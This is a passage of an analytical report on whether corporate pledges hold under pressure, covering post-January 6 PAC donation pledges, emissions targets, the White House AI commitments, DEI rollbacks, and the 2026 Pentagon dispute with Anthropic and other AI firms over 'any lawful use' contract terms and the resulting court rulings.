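The 94% in the last row includes some companies that CREW acknowledges did not technically violate their pledges when they resumed giving, because those pledges were temporary or limited. Disney, for example, had promised only to suspend donations during 2021, and resumed them in July 2022. By CREW's count, only six companies promised to stop permanently. One of them, Hewlett Packard, said it would close its PAC and then started giving to objectors.

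Counts of kept pledges can differ widely depending on what is treated as a broken one. After one year, CREW had already found 130 of 231 giving again, while CBS News' *Most, but not all, corporations kept their post-January 6 PAC pledges* reported a count by the newsletter Popular Information in which 79 major corporations were still keeping their promise. The Popular Information count concerned direct donations to objectors. CREW's two-year count also required companies to have given nothing to the party committees that support objectors.

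The pace of the losses is more informative than the final total. If weak pledges fail first, the survivors should be tougher on average and failures should slow. They did slow at first, from about 36% of the remaining companies resuming giving in the second year to roughly 30% a year over the next nineteen months. Then about 59% of the remaining companies resumed giving in around twelve months. CREW attributes this to Trump's victory in November 2024, which returned him to the presidency with his supporters in control of both houses of Congress. The numbers are small, and CREW had by then added newer politicians to its list, which may have caught a few more companies. Even so, the timing fits a rise in pressure better than fading memories. The food company General Mills had kept its pledge for four years when it gave $1,000 to an objector in March 2025.

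CREW also describes corporate PACs giving more to individual politicians as they gained power. Mike Johnson, an objector, raised $480,250 from corporate PACs in 2022 and more than $1.9 million in 2024, his first full year as Speaker of the House. Amazon's and FedEx's PACs gave him nothing in 2022 and thousands of dollars in 2024. The pledge became riskier for companies to keep once the politicians it targeted moved from the minority to running the House.

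By January 2026, Popular Information could name ten companies that still kept the pledge, including Nike, Airbnb, Expedia and Clorox. Several of the ten gave up little by keeping it. The appliance maker Whirlpool had closed its PAC in 2023, so it could no longer break the pledge. The electricity supplier Eversource made few political donations of any kind. CREW's *Promises kept* reports that the ride-hailing company Lyft had never given to the objectors.

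Companies without pledges also changed their behaviour. *For Reputation's Sake* (Cohen 2025) compares donations to objectors and to other members of Congress before and after the attack. Donations to objectors dropped sharply, but the drop shrank over the 2022 and 2024 election cycles. Companies that had promised to cut objectors off reduced their donations most, but most large companies reduced theirs too. Some of what looks like promise-keeping was therefore part of a general mood among large companies.

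The drop was large enough for politicians to notice. Meli and Gawehns found in *Guardians of Democracy?* that in the 2021–22 cycle, a House Republican who had voted to certify the election received nearly $180,000 more from Fortune 500 PACs than one who had objected. Yet 70% of those PACs still gave to at least one objector, compared with 82% in the 2018 cycle. Li and DiSalvo found that the objectors, whom the pledges were supposed to punish, turned to other sources of money, relying more on small donors and on PACs from conservative industries.

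### Why defence contractors went back early

The five largest US defence contractors were all donating to objectors again by April 2021, according to Defense News (2022). However, its earlier article *Defense firms quietly resume political giving after post-insurrection pause* (2021) reported that one of them, Raytheon, was still holding back that June. The exact date is therefore uncertain for at least one company, but the pause was short either way. By the autumn of 2022, the five had given objectors nearly $2 million.

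These companies had unusually strong reasons not to offend Congress, which must approve spending on every weapon the Pentagon buys. *Publicly Funded Weapons Companies Donate to Election Objectors* (Moore, 2021) reported that Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and BAE Systems each drew more than 85% of their 2019 revenue from government. The companies also resumed donating just as work began on the annual defence bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Defense Giants Renew Giving to Republican Election Objectors*. Waiting another six months would have meant not donating during the part of the year that mattered most to them.

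Loren Thompson, a consultant to Lockheed, told Defense News that the contractors "have to be on good terms with their political customer". An unnamed defence lobbyist added that congressional offices would remember who had stopped giving. The distribution of donations supports their accounts. Mike Rogers, the senior Republican on the House Armed Services Committee and an objector, received at least $89,500 from the five companies, while Adam Smith, the Democrat who chaired the committee, received $45,000.

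Consumer companies, by contrast, faced pressure to stop giving. The carmaker Toyota had given to 37 objectors by July 2021, when activists threatened a boycott and a campaign group began advertising against it. Toyota then said it would stop. Lockheed had few consumers who could threaten a boycott.

The contrast fits resource dependence theory, but it makes the evidence on wording even harder to interpret. Defence firms had mostly announced general pauses and reviews rather than freezes aimed at objectors. Companies that depended on Congress may well have chosen loose wording because they expected to go back, in which case dependence would explain both the vague promise and the early return.

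### Emissions targets that ended in 2020

Almost no one followed corporate emissions targets, whereas the donation pledges drew close attention, at least at first. Of the 1,041 companies in the emissions study described earlier, 88 missed their 2020 target and 320 never disclosed an outcome.

*Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2023), an earlier version of the study, draws its sample from reports that companies filed with CDP, an organisation that collects climate disclosures. The sample includes only targets that ran for more than three years and covered more than 80% of a company's emissions from its own operations or from the energy it buys. Jiang, Kim and Lu chose these criteria to capture the most visible promises, the ones most likely to appear in a press release.

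Companies that missed a target seldom admitted it. Sustainability reports were available for 78 of the 88 that did so. Only 26 acknowledged that the target was incomplete, and 16 used plain words such as "missing". None of the 88 issued a press release about the failure. The pandemic seems a poor explanation for the 320 targets that disappeared, since only 15% of those companies stopped reporting in 2020 and the group had tended to be behind schedule in earlier years.

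Jiang and colleagues then looked for a penalty for missing targets. They found no significant reaction in share prices or trading volumes around 11 October 2021, when CDP made the outcomes available to investors. The trading volumes are stronger evidence than the prices, because some investors might have been glad that a company had not spent money on cutting emissions, but investors who cared either way should have traded. Compared with companies that met their targets, those that missed them also saw no significant worsening in their environmental ratings or media coverage, and no significant change in shareholder proposals on the environment.

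Companies could benefit from announcing a target yet face no measurable loss when it ended. In the same sample, 194 companies that announced new targets between 2010 and 2021 attracted 218 news articles, and their environmental scores from two rating agencies rose by 2.1% and 3.9%.

The press reported only three of the failures, those of FedEx, the food company Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan. The articles on Kraft Heinz and FedEx put the missed target in the headline. Over almost two weeks that followed, Kraft Heinz shares returned 5.8% less than expected and FedEx shares 4.2% less. Both companies received environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. This is what one would expect if missed targets usually have few consequences because they get little attention, but two companies are far too few to show it, and plenty of other news can move share prices over that period.

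Companies in countries that require environmental disclosure by law were less likely to have met their target and more likely to have let it disappear. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that publishing data has little effect when nobody reads it.

These results also need care when applied to pledges under pressure, because nobody with power over these companies is known to have demanded that they drop their targets. The banks that later left climate alliances did face such demands. Most of the failures in the study probably reflect cost or neglect. The study is good evidence of how little public penalty a broken pledge can bring when nobody is watching, but it offers almost none on whether companies resist a customer who wants a pledge dropped.

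### The White House AI commitments

Wang and colleagues came closest to counting kept and broken pledges by AI companies, in their study of the 2023 White House commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 items, taken word for word from the text, and scored 16 companies on each. A company earned one point if its own public documents showed that it had fulfilled the item, and zero otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-item pairs, using information the companies had released by the end of 2024, and the whole team settled disagreements.

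OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first companies, came last with 13%. The average was 54% according to the published abstract and 53.3% according to the results section, but the individual scores in that section average 52.5%. The weakest major area was the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, which a thief would need in order to copy it. Companies averaged 17% on that commitment, according to the abstract. The results section's figure of 22.9% must be wrong, because eleven companies scored zero and the other five scored at most two-thirds, which limits the average to about 21%.

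These scores measure disclosure, and companies have sensible reasons not to publish the details of their security. High scores can also be misleading. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, partly because half of them made no such products and got the points automatically. Every company reported what its models could do, but companies would have wanted to advertise that even without a pledge.

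The exercise does show that vague promises are hard to judge. The two scorers used the same documents and criteria but disagreed on 117 of the 480 items, or about a quarter. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording and uneven documentation. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse material. If trained researchers can't agree on whether a company has kept a promise, the public is unlikely to agree either.

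These figures don't show whether pledges survive pressure, so it would be a mistake to cite the 54% average as the share of AI pledges that hold when a government presses companies to drop them. The Trump administration rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on AI but left the companies' voluntary commitments alone, and the study records no attempt by a customer to have any of them removed. Most of the eight commitments are promises to do extra work, such as testing or reporting, which a customer has little reason to oppose.

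### Diversity programmes and federal contracts

The US government used its contracts to put pressure on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes. Trump's Executive Order 14173 of January 2025 requires federal contractors to certify that they run no DEI programmes that violate anti-discrimination law, as Law and the Workplace's *New EO Targets Racially Discriminatory DEI Activities by Federal Contractors and Subcontractors* (2026) explains. The order also invoked the False Claims Act, the main US law against defrauding the government. According to Blank Rome's *Living With The EO 14173 Certification Requirement For Federal Contractors* (2026), this signalled substantial financial exposure for contractors. A contractor with a doubtful programme therefore risked financial liability as well as the loss of the contract.

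No available count reliably compares how many contractors and how many other companies dropped their programmes. Such a comparison could show what a powerful customer can do, because contractors faced the threat directly and other companies mostly did not.

The closest thing to such a count is the Corporate Equality Index, a survey of workplace policies for LGBTQ employees run by the Human Rights Campaign, an advocacy group. The number of Fortune 500 companies taking part fell from 377 in 2025 to 131 in 2026 (Fox Business, *DEI disclosure participation plummets among major companies as corporate pullback continues*, 2026). The Human Rights Campaign noted that many of those that left were federal contractors. The share of contractors or of other companies that left can't be calculated without knowing how many contractors stayed and how many other companies left.

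*Human Rights Campaign's Equality Index sees a 65% decline in Fortune 500* (Parisi, 2026) reports that total participation barely changed, at about 1,450 businesses. Smaller companies must have replaced the large ones that left. Large companies are more likely to hold federal contracts, but they are also more attractive targets for activists and journalists, so their size could explain the departures even without any threat from the government as a customer.

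A company can leave a survey without ending the programmes it covers. Hotspots Magazine's *More than half of Fortune 500 abandon HRC LGBTQ survey* (2026) reports that every policy the index measures held steady or became more common. That finding comes from companies that were still willing to answer. If it holds more widely, many companies cut what they said in public but kept doing what they had done before, which is the reverse of the usual worry about corporate pledges. A company trying to avoid a hostile official has good reason to do this.

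Even with better data on contractors, it would be hard to tell which of them had broken a voluntary commitment. The same executive order revoked a 1965 rule that had required contractors to look for and remove barriers to equal employment. A contractor that ended a programme in 2025 may have dropped a voluntary commitment, or may just have stopped doing something the law no longer required. Contractors under the agency that enforced the rule employ more than 20% of the workforce, according to National Partnership for Women & Families' *Legislative Recommendations for Anti-discrimination and Equal Employment Opportunity Requirements in Federal Contracting* (2026). The government's demand has also changed since 2025. An order in March 2026 added a contract clause that covers only race and ethnicity, which is narrower than the 2025 order, according to Cooley's *Executive Order Targets Federal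 Contractors' Racially Discriminatory DEI Activities* (2026).

There is better evidence on companies that kept their commitments. *Markets Do Not Punish Firms for Maintaining DEI*, published by the University of California, Berkeley, in August 2026, compared S&P 500 companies that kept their diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) commitments with those that rolled them back. *Turns out, keeping DEI didn't cost companies a thing* (Dunham, 2026) reports that the study classified companies in four ways, using public statements, regulatory filings, shareholder votes and outside trackers. None of the four classifications showed a meaningful difference in share returns or revenue between the two groups. Some of the spending that Target lost went to its rival Costco, which had kept its DEI programmes, but the study found no lasting gap between their share prices.

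Many executives had expected that keeping their programmes would hurt their companies, so they may have overestimated the threat. But the study can't show whether this was true for contractors, because companies chose whether to keep their programmes, and those with the most to fear from the government may have been the first to drop them. An average across the whole index could also hide heavy losses at a few firms that depend on federal money. Costco, which sells groceries to the public, could refuse much more easily than a shipbuilder could have.

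### Wording and attention

The donation pledges give the best evidence on wording, and they suggest that a pledge can be specific in at least two ways. The longest-lasting group of pledges specified who would get no money, but very few specified for how long, which left companies free to decide when they had done enough. Amazon, for example, pointed out when it resumed giving in September 2022 that more than 21 months had passed.

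Public attention is also associated with keeping pledges. Cohen found that more visible companies kept a greater distance from objectors, and the missed emissions targets, which almost nobody noticed, brought no measurable penalty. But visible companies also tend to sell to consumers and to depend less on Congress, so it is hard to know whether visibility or one of these other traits protected their pledges. Continued scrutiny was clearly not enough by itself. CREW spent more than four years publishing the names of companies that gave way, and the number holding out kept falling.

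A larger gap is that all these counts rarely record what anyone asked companies to do. Campaign finance filings show that the insurer Allstate resumed donations in August 2022. One recipient, Representative Blaine Luetkemeyer, sat on the committee that oversees financial services and had reportedly threatened to put companies that stopped giving to him on an "enemies list". CREW thinks this pressure is probably why Allstate resumed donating, and it may be right, but the filings contain only dates and amounts.

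## The Pentagon's 2026 demand for unrestricted lawful use of AI models

In the winter of 2025–26, by contrast, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, openly told four competing suppliers that it wanted to use their AI models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI had each signed a contract in July 2025, worth up to $200 million, to build prototype AI tools for the military. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said he wanted to give all of them "the same exact terms", as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted versions of the lawful-use clause, and Anthropic refused it.

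This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison of how companies respond to the same buyer, but the evidence is uneven. Anthropic's lawsuit put its emails and sworn statements on the public record. Most of what the other three companies signed is still secret.

### What Anthropic had already loosened

Anthropic was an early and willing military supplier. US defence and intelligence agencies had used its AI model, Claude, since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had relaxed its rules for these customers so that by January 2026 they could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, collect some kinds of intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. Throughout,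 it had prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks targets with no human involved.

Michael thought the remaining rules were absurd for a military customer. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that when he took over the AI portfolio in August 2025 he found "25 pages of terms and conditions of things I can't do", including planning missile strikes. Under pressure during the talks, Anthropic agreed to drop most of these restrictions, and by the end only the two prohibitions were in dispute.

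Anthropic had little besides the contract to enforce those two limits. It could not see what the military asked Claude, and it could not alter the model or shut it down after delivery. Claude Gov included software that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had also built safeguards for the two limits into its models, but the District Court found that it had no technical means of enforcing the usage policy on military users. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (The Intercept, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg News he did not know whether Claude had played a part in an air strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren.

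### The directive, the meeting and the deadline

The demand began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon was discussing whether to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, made this general policy in a memo on AI strategy. He called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*) and gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. Under this wording, the use of AI need only meet the legal standard that the department applies to force in general (Defense One, 2026).

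Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, attended, and the government did not dispute her account of the meeting. She said Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but told them the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".

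He also threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from every federal agency and from anyone affiliated with the department. His second threat was to invoke the Defense Production Act, under which he said he could declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused the demand on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated the company as a security risk and the other treated its product as indispensable. He offered to help the military move to another supplier if the department preferred one.

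At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that depended on it. Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation a little over an hour later and signed the formal version on 3 March. A federal judge ruled the designation unlawful in August.

The threat was credible partly because the department had started arranging substitutes. On the day of the meeting, a senior official told Semafor that xAI was already on board and other companies were close to agreement (Albergotti, 2026, *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*). But the replacements were not ready. Michael conceded that Claude had become "deeply embedded" in the department, and the military could keep using it during the phase-out. The Wall Street Journal reported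 in March that US Central Command had used Claude in its bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, despite Hegseth's ban.

### An email sent after the designation

Michael and Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. On the morning of 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here."

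The email also shows that Michael thought little still divided them. He said he had taken the word "unlawful" out of the section on bulk data collection, which largely restored Anthropic's wording from the night before. He still required one change, replacing "only as permitted under" with "in accordance with". The first phrase arguably requires a law that allows the collection, while the second arguably requires only that no law forbids it. Anthropic's complaint was about surveillance that the law had failed to address, so the choice of phrase could have decided whether the limit had any effect.

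Michael described his draft as a significant concession, and he had an interest in making it sound like one. Still, the email suggests the department's position was softer than Hegseth's public statement that it "has never wavered and will never waver". Amodei and Michael were still talking on 5 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026). If that week had gone slightly differently, the department might have backed down and signed a contract with most of Anthropic's surveillance language in it.

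### What each company's terms allow

| Term | Anthropic (proposed, not signed) | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines a forbidden use | The contract, for two named uses | Mainly existing law and department policy | Mainly the law; the contract also names two uses to avoid | The law, as far as is publicly known |
| Seller's veto over lawful operations | None; Anthropic offered to disclaim one | None in the published text, but OpenAI says it runs filters that could block a request | Expressly none | Not public |
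| Control of safety filters | Anthropic trains the model but cannot change it after delivery | OpenAI, by its own account | Google must adjust them at the government's request | Not public |
| Limits beyond existing law | Yes, on both uses | Perhaps, on purchased personal data | Possibly in wording, with no clear means of enforcement | None known |

Hegseth's main accusation was that Anthropic wanted a veto, but Heck swore that the company had offered a clause disclaiming any right to control or veto lawful operational decisions. Google's contract reportedly contains a similar disclaimer. The real dispute was over limits set in advance. A buyer may reasonably feel that a ban on a whole category of operations amounts to a veto, but such a ban doesn't require anyone to consult the supplier about individual decisions.

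#### OpenAI

OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline, and published extracts the next day. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. The first two are essentially the same as Anthropic's.

The contract wording is weaker than OpenAI's public red lines. The department may use the system "for all lawful purposes", and the contract bars the system from directing autonomous weapons on its own only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If none of these requires human control over a particular weapon, the clause permits a use that OpenAI's red line forbids.

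OpenAI responds that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so later changes can't loosen the limits. The published text only partly supports this. A sentence about testing gives the date of the department's directive on autonomous weapons, 25 January 2023, but the clause about human control has no date. The missing date matters because in June 2026 Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days.

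The surveillance terms changed within days. The original clause barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with" existing legal authorities, so it mostly restated the law. After public criticism, OpenAI announced an addition on 2 March that prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. Amodei had objected to monitoring with purchased data because current law lets the government buy such records without a warrant. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

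The addition probably goes beyond existing law, though "deliberate" leaves room for incidental collection, and the preceding clause begins with "consistent with applicable laws". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) cited an Axios report that the parties had not formally signed the revision by 3 March. But a few days of bad publicity seem to have changed the positions of both OpenAI and the department, which is some evidence that public attention can strengthen a commitment as well as protect one.

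OpenAI relies more on controlling the model after sale than on the contract's wording. It says it retains "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, runs the model only in the cloud, and keeps security-cleared staff involved. It can also run and update classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model produces. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself, which the contract doesn't provide. This argument is fair for a drone that has lost its connection, but less persuasive for target selection, because a model in a data centre could select targets for any weapon with a network link.

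Anthropic insisted on strong wording but had almost no way to enforce it, while OpenAI accepted weaker wording and said it could still enforce its limits. If OpenAI's description is accurate, its arrangement could stop some uses that Anthropic would never have learned about. But that description comes almost entirely from OpenAI. In March, The Intercept (2026) objected that the company had released only snippets, so outsiders had to take its claims on trust.

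The government has since moved against this kind of control too. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, directs agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of a military AI system, disable it or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, subject to waivers of up to a year. A filter that OpenAI can tighten on its own seems to give the company the ability to prevent use. The filter may survive if the department approves it, but OpenAI would then no longer have full discretion over it.

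#### Google and xAI

Google's agreement came two months later. On 28 April The Information reported that Google would let the Pentagon use its models in classified work for "any lawful government purpose". Under the contract wording that PYMNTS reproduced, the system "should not be used" to watch people inside the United States on a mass scale or to run autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight and control". The oversight condition may apply to both uses, in which case even mass surveillance would be acceptable with enough oversight. The published wording does not define "appropriate".

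Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, and gave up any right to veto lawful decisions about use. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) described the deal as reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google's AI unit DeepMind, said the company was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Turner was not neutral, having spent two months trying to prevent the deal, but the quoted wording supports him, because "should not" is weak language for a contract. Google also can't use its filters to enforce that language if it must loosen them on request.

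Google pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms. A company that has accepted an "any lawful use" clause can still decline a particular project, because the clause governs how the customer uses a product it has bought and doesn't require the seller to build others. But withdrawing from the contest doesn't limit how the military uses Google's general-purpose model.

Very little is public about xAI's terms. The company had accepted the demand by 24 February, before the other two, and there is no public sign that it sought limits. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon later accepted similar terms, according to Fortune (2026).

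### The contracts and "minimal refusal rates"

In September 2026 The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that it had obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The documents cover the 2025 agreements with all four companies and some later amendments. Each company had agreed to brief the military on AI, run simulated exercises with it and help refine the company's models for uses that included intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems".

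Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI and warfare, told The Intercept that the last phrase casts doubt on the companies' claims to have firm limits. The phrase shows that Anthropic and OpenAI were closer to military development than their public statements suggested, but not that either broke a promise, since an autonomous system need not be a weapon. Amodei had also said publicly that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital, and had offered to work with the department on making them reliable.

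OpenAI's amended contract of 27 February has a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. The released documents for Google and xAI have no such section. The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalent classified-network contracts, so the absence is only weak evidence that OpenAI won a protection the others lack.

The most contested document is an earlier version of OpenAI's amendment, which defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported that a separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted this version.

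OpenAI's spokesperson said the Pentagon had proposed the phrase in a draft, but OpenAI had rejected it and the signed contract did not contain it. The Pentagon also says that none of its active contracts with OpenAI contains the phrase. But The Intercept had asked only for final documents, none of the released pages was marked as a draft, and the government's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version. The lawyer withdrew that confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days after that, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and promised the correct one, but gave no firm date.

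The Intercept disclosed that it has a separate copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, but the reversal came from the government. The February amendment keeps the heading under which the phrase had appeared, but the government redacted everything beneath it. Releasing the signed text would settle the matter, and neither party had done so when the article appeared.

Both sides agree that the department asked for the phrase, or at least drafted it. That suggests it wanted more than the removal of legal restrictions. A model that refuses a request limits its user whatever the contract permits, so a buyer who wants every lawful use also has reason to want a model that rarely refuses. A seller that keeps the right to train and filter its model can also keep some limits after it has given up the contractual ones.

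### Should a supplier limit lawful military operations?

The government's first argument is about democratic authority. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws and courts can enforce them, while Amodei is unelected. Michael compared AI to aircraft in a podcast interview quoted in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026), saying that Boeing doesn't tell the military where it can fly a plane it has bought. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a critic of military AI, raised a similar concern, telling The Intercept that private corporations should not make decisions in warfare that are a state's responsibility.

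There is also a practical argument for unrestricted lawful use. Michael asked Anthropic what would happen if hypersonic missiles were approaching and the military had 90 seconds to respond. He says its leaders told him to call them when he needed an exception. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said every draft it proposed had allowed missile defence. But even on Anthropic's account, someone had to think of missile defence and write it in. Michael replied that he couldn't foresee every exception for a department of three million people. CDR Salamander, a pseudonymous military blogger, recalled having to plan operations in Afghanistan around the rules that each allied government set for its own troops. A military that buys from dozens of AI suppliers, each with its own list of forbidden uses, could have to plan around those lists in the same way.

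The first argument for the seller is that the department doesn't have to buy. Declining to sell a product for a certain use is different from controlling an army, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with a handover. It also knew things about the product that the buyer might not. In his email of 15 January, Amodei based the proposed limits on how the models behave and fail, and said they weren't meant to second-guess military expertise. The aircraft analogy can also support the seller here, because manufacturers tell their customers what speeds and loads an aircraft can't safely take.

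The word "lawful" also gives the buyer more freedom than it seems to. The executive branch writes many of the rules that determine what is lawful for the military, including the directive on autonomous weapons, and can rewrite them without Congress. Amodei argued that surveillance law is out of date. It lets the government buy records of people's movements and web browsing, and AI can now assemble millions of these records into profiles of individuals. A supplier that waits for the law to change may help build a surveillance system before anyone debates it.

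These arguments apply differently to the two uses. Anthropic's case on weapons was mostly about reliability, on which a manufacturer has real expertise, and it would weaken as the models improved. On surveillance, the company made a political judgement that current law permits too much. The objection about unelected executives is therefore strongest on surveillance, but a government's promise to obey the law also offers the least protection there.

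The government's argument seems strong enough to justify buying from another supplier. It gives much less support to punishing a company for declining, since the department's authority over military operations doesn't depend on any one company's willingness to sell. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argued that Congress should set these rules instead of leaving them to "bilateral haggling between a defense secretary and a startup CEO". Both sides could accept that in principle, but Axios reported in late April that Congress had stalled.

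### Why the comparison can't isolate a cause

Only two of the four companies clearly brought a relevant commitment to the negotiations. Google had deleted its promise on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, and xAI isn't known to have made one. OpenAI had dropped its blanket ban on military use in 2024 but announced red lines on the contested uses. The Google and xAI cases therefore show what companies accept when they have few commitments to defend, but provide almost no evidence about whether a pledge survives pressure.

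By the definitions used here, Anthropic kept its two limits. OpenAI's case is harder to judge. Its website still lists its red lines, and the company says its technical controls enforce them, but the published contract narrows the one on weapons. Outsiders can't inspect the filters and oversight terms that determine whether OpenAI's conduct matches the website or only the contract.

The companies also faced different versions of the demand. Anthropic was the established supplier on classified networks, and the department wanted it to remove limits it already had. The others were mostly negotiating to get onto those networks. Being established gave Anthropic some leverage, since replacing Claude would take months, but it also made the limits more irritating to a customer that at first had no alternative. No public record shows Hegseth threatening the other three with a designation, but their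 decisions weren't independent of Anthropic's, since OpenAI signed on the day he announced Anthropic's designation and Google signed after watching the consequences for two months.

Size and leadership could explain part of the result. Google has large businesses that don't depend on AI contracts, so it might have been able to afford to refuse, but those businesses also give the government more ways to pressure it. Anthropic's leaders described the two limits as part of the reason the company exists, so giving them up may have been harder for Anthropic than for other companies. With only one company of each kind, nobody can separate these effects.

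Politics may matter even more. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Michael linked it to the Biden administration's attempts to regulate AI. Amodei had published a long essay on AI and authoritarianism in January and told his staff that the department disfavoured the company partly because it hadn't supported Trump. On 2 March the department accepted OpenAI's ban on using purchased data to track Americans, and two days later it was negotiating with Anthropic over a few words about bulk data. If the two surveillance clauses were that close, the wording of the limits can't fully explain why OpenAI got a contract and Anthropic got a designation.

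## What refusing cost Anthropic and what the courts decided

Two federal courts have since disagreed about why Anthropic received its designation. In August 2026 a judge in San Francisco found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public. In September an appeals court in Washington found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. A supplier that refused without public criticism might have lost only the contract if the San Francisco judge is right, but if the appeals court is right, refusing was enough to get a supplier excluded.

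### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth excluded Anthropic under two laws at once, and they define a supply chain risk differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
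| With what effect | Surveil, deny, disrupt or degrade the system | Surveil, deny, disrupt or manipulate the product |
| Warning to the supplier | No advance notice required | Notice and a chance to respond first, unless the need is urgent |
| Where to challenge it | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by 2 to 1 (25 September) |

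Congress wrote section 3252 because it worried in 2010 that global supply chains had left defence systems open to attack. Section 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The legal blog Notice & Comment describes it as rarely used and points out that the department could have wound down its dealings with Anthropic through ordinary procurement channels.

Anthropic had to bring two cases because only the D.C. Circuit can review an exclusion under section 4713. It filed both on 9 March. The California case covered the section 3252 designation and two broader measures from 27 February: Trump's ban on federal agencies using Claude, and Hegseth's order that no military contractor "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", even for work unrelated to defence.

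### The California rulings

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction that blocked all three measures while the case continued. The order did not require the department to use Claude or prevent it from switching to other suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency suspension of the order.

In the final judgment for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Lin found that the government had retaliated against protected speech and denied Anthropic a fair hearing. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth had announced the outcome. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. In court the government stopped defending that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI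 model. Its remaining objection was that the department could not trust Anthropic, which Michael blamed partly on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

Lin also held that section 3252 applies to covert acts such as planting malicious code, not to open insistence on a contract term. The department had also broken its own regulations, which call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The assessment came instead from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. Nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered milder measures, which the law requires.

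The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order to contractors, and did not defend it. But Anthropic lost one constitutional claim, that Trump had no power to issue the ban on agencies.

### How the appeals court read "manipulate" and "deny"

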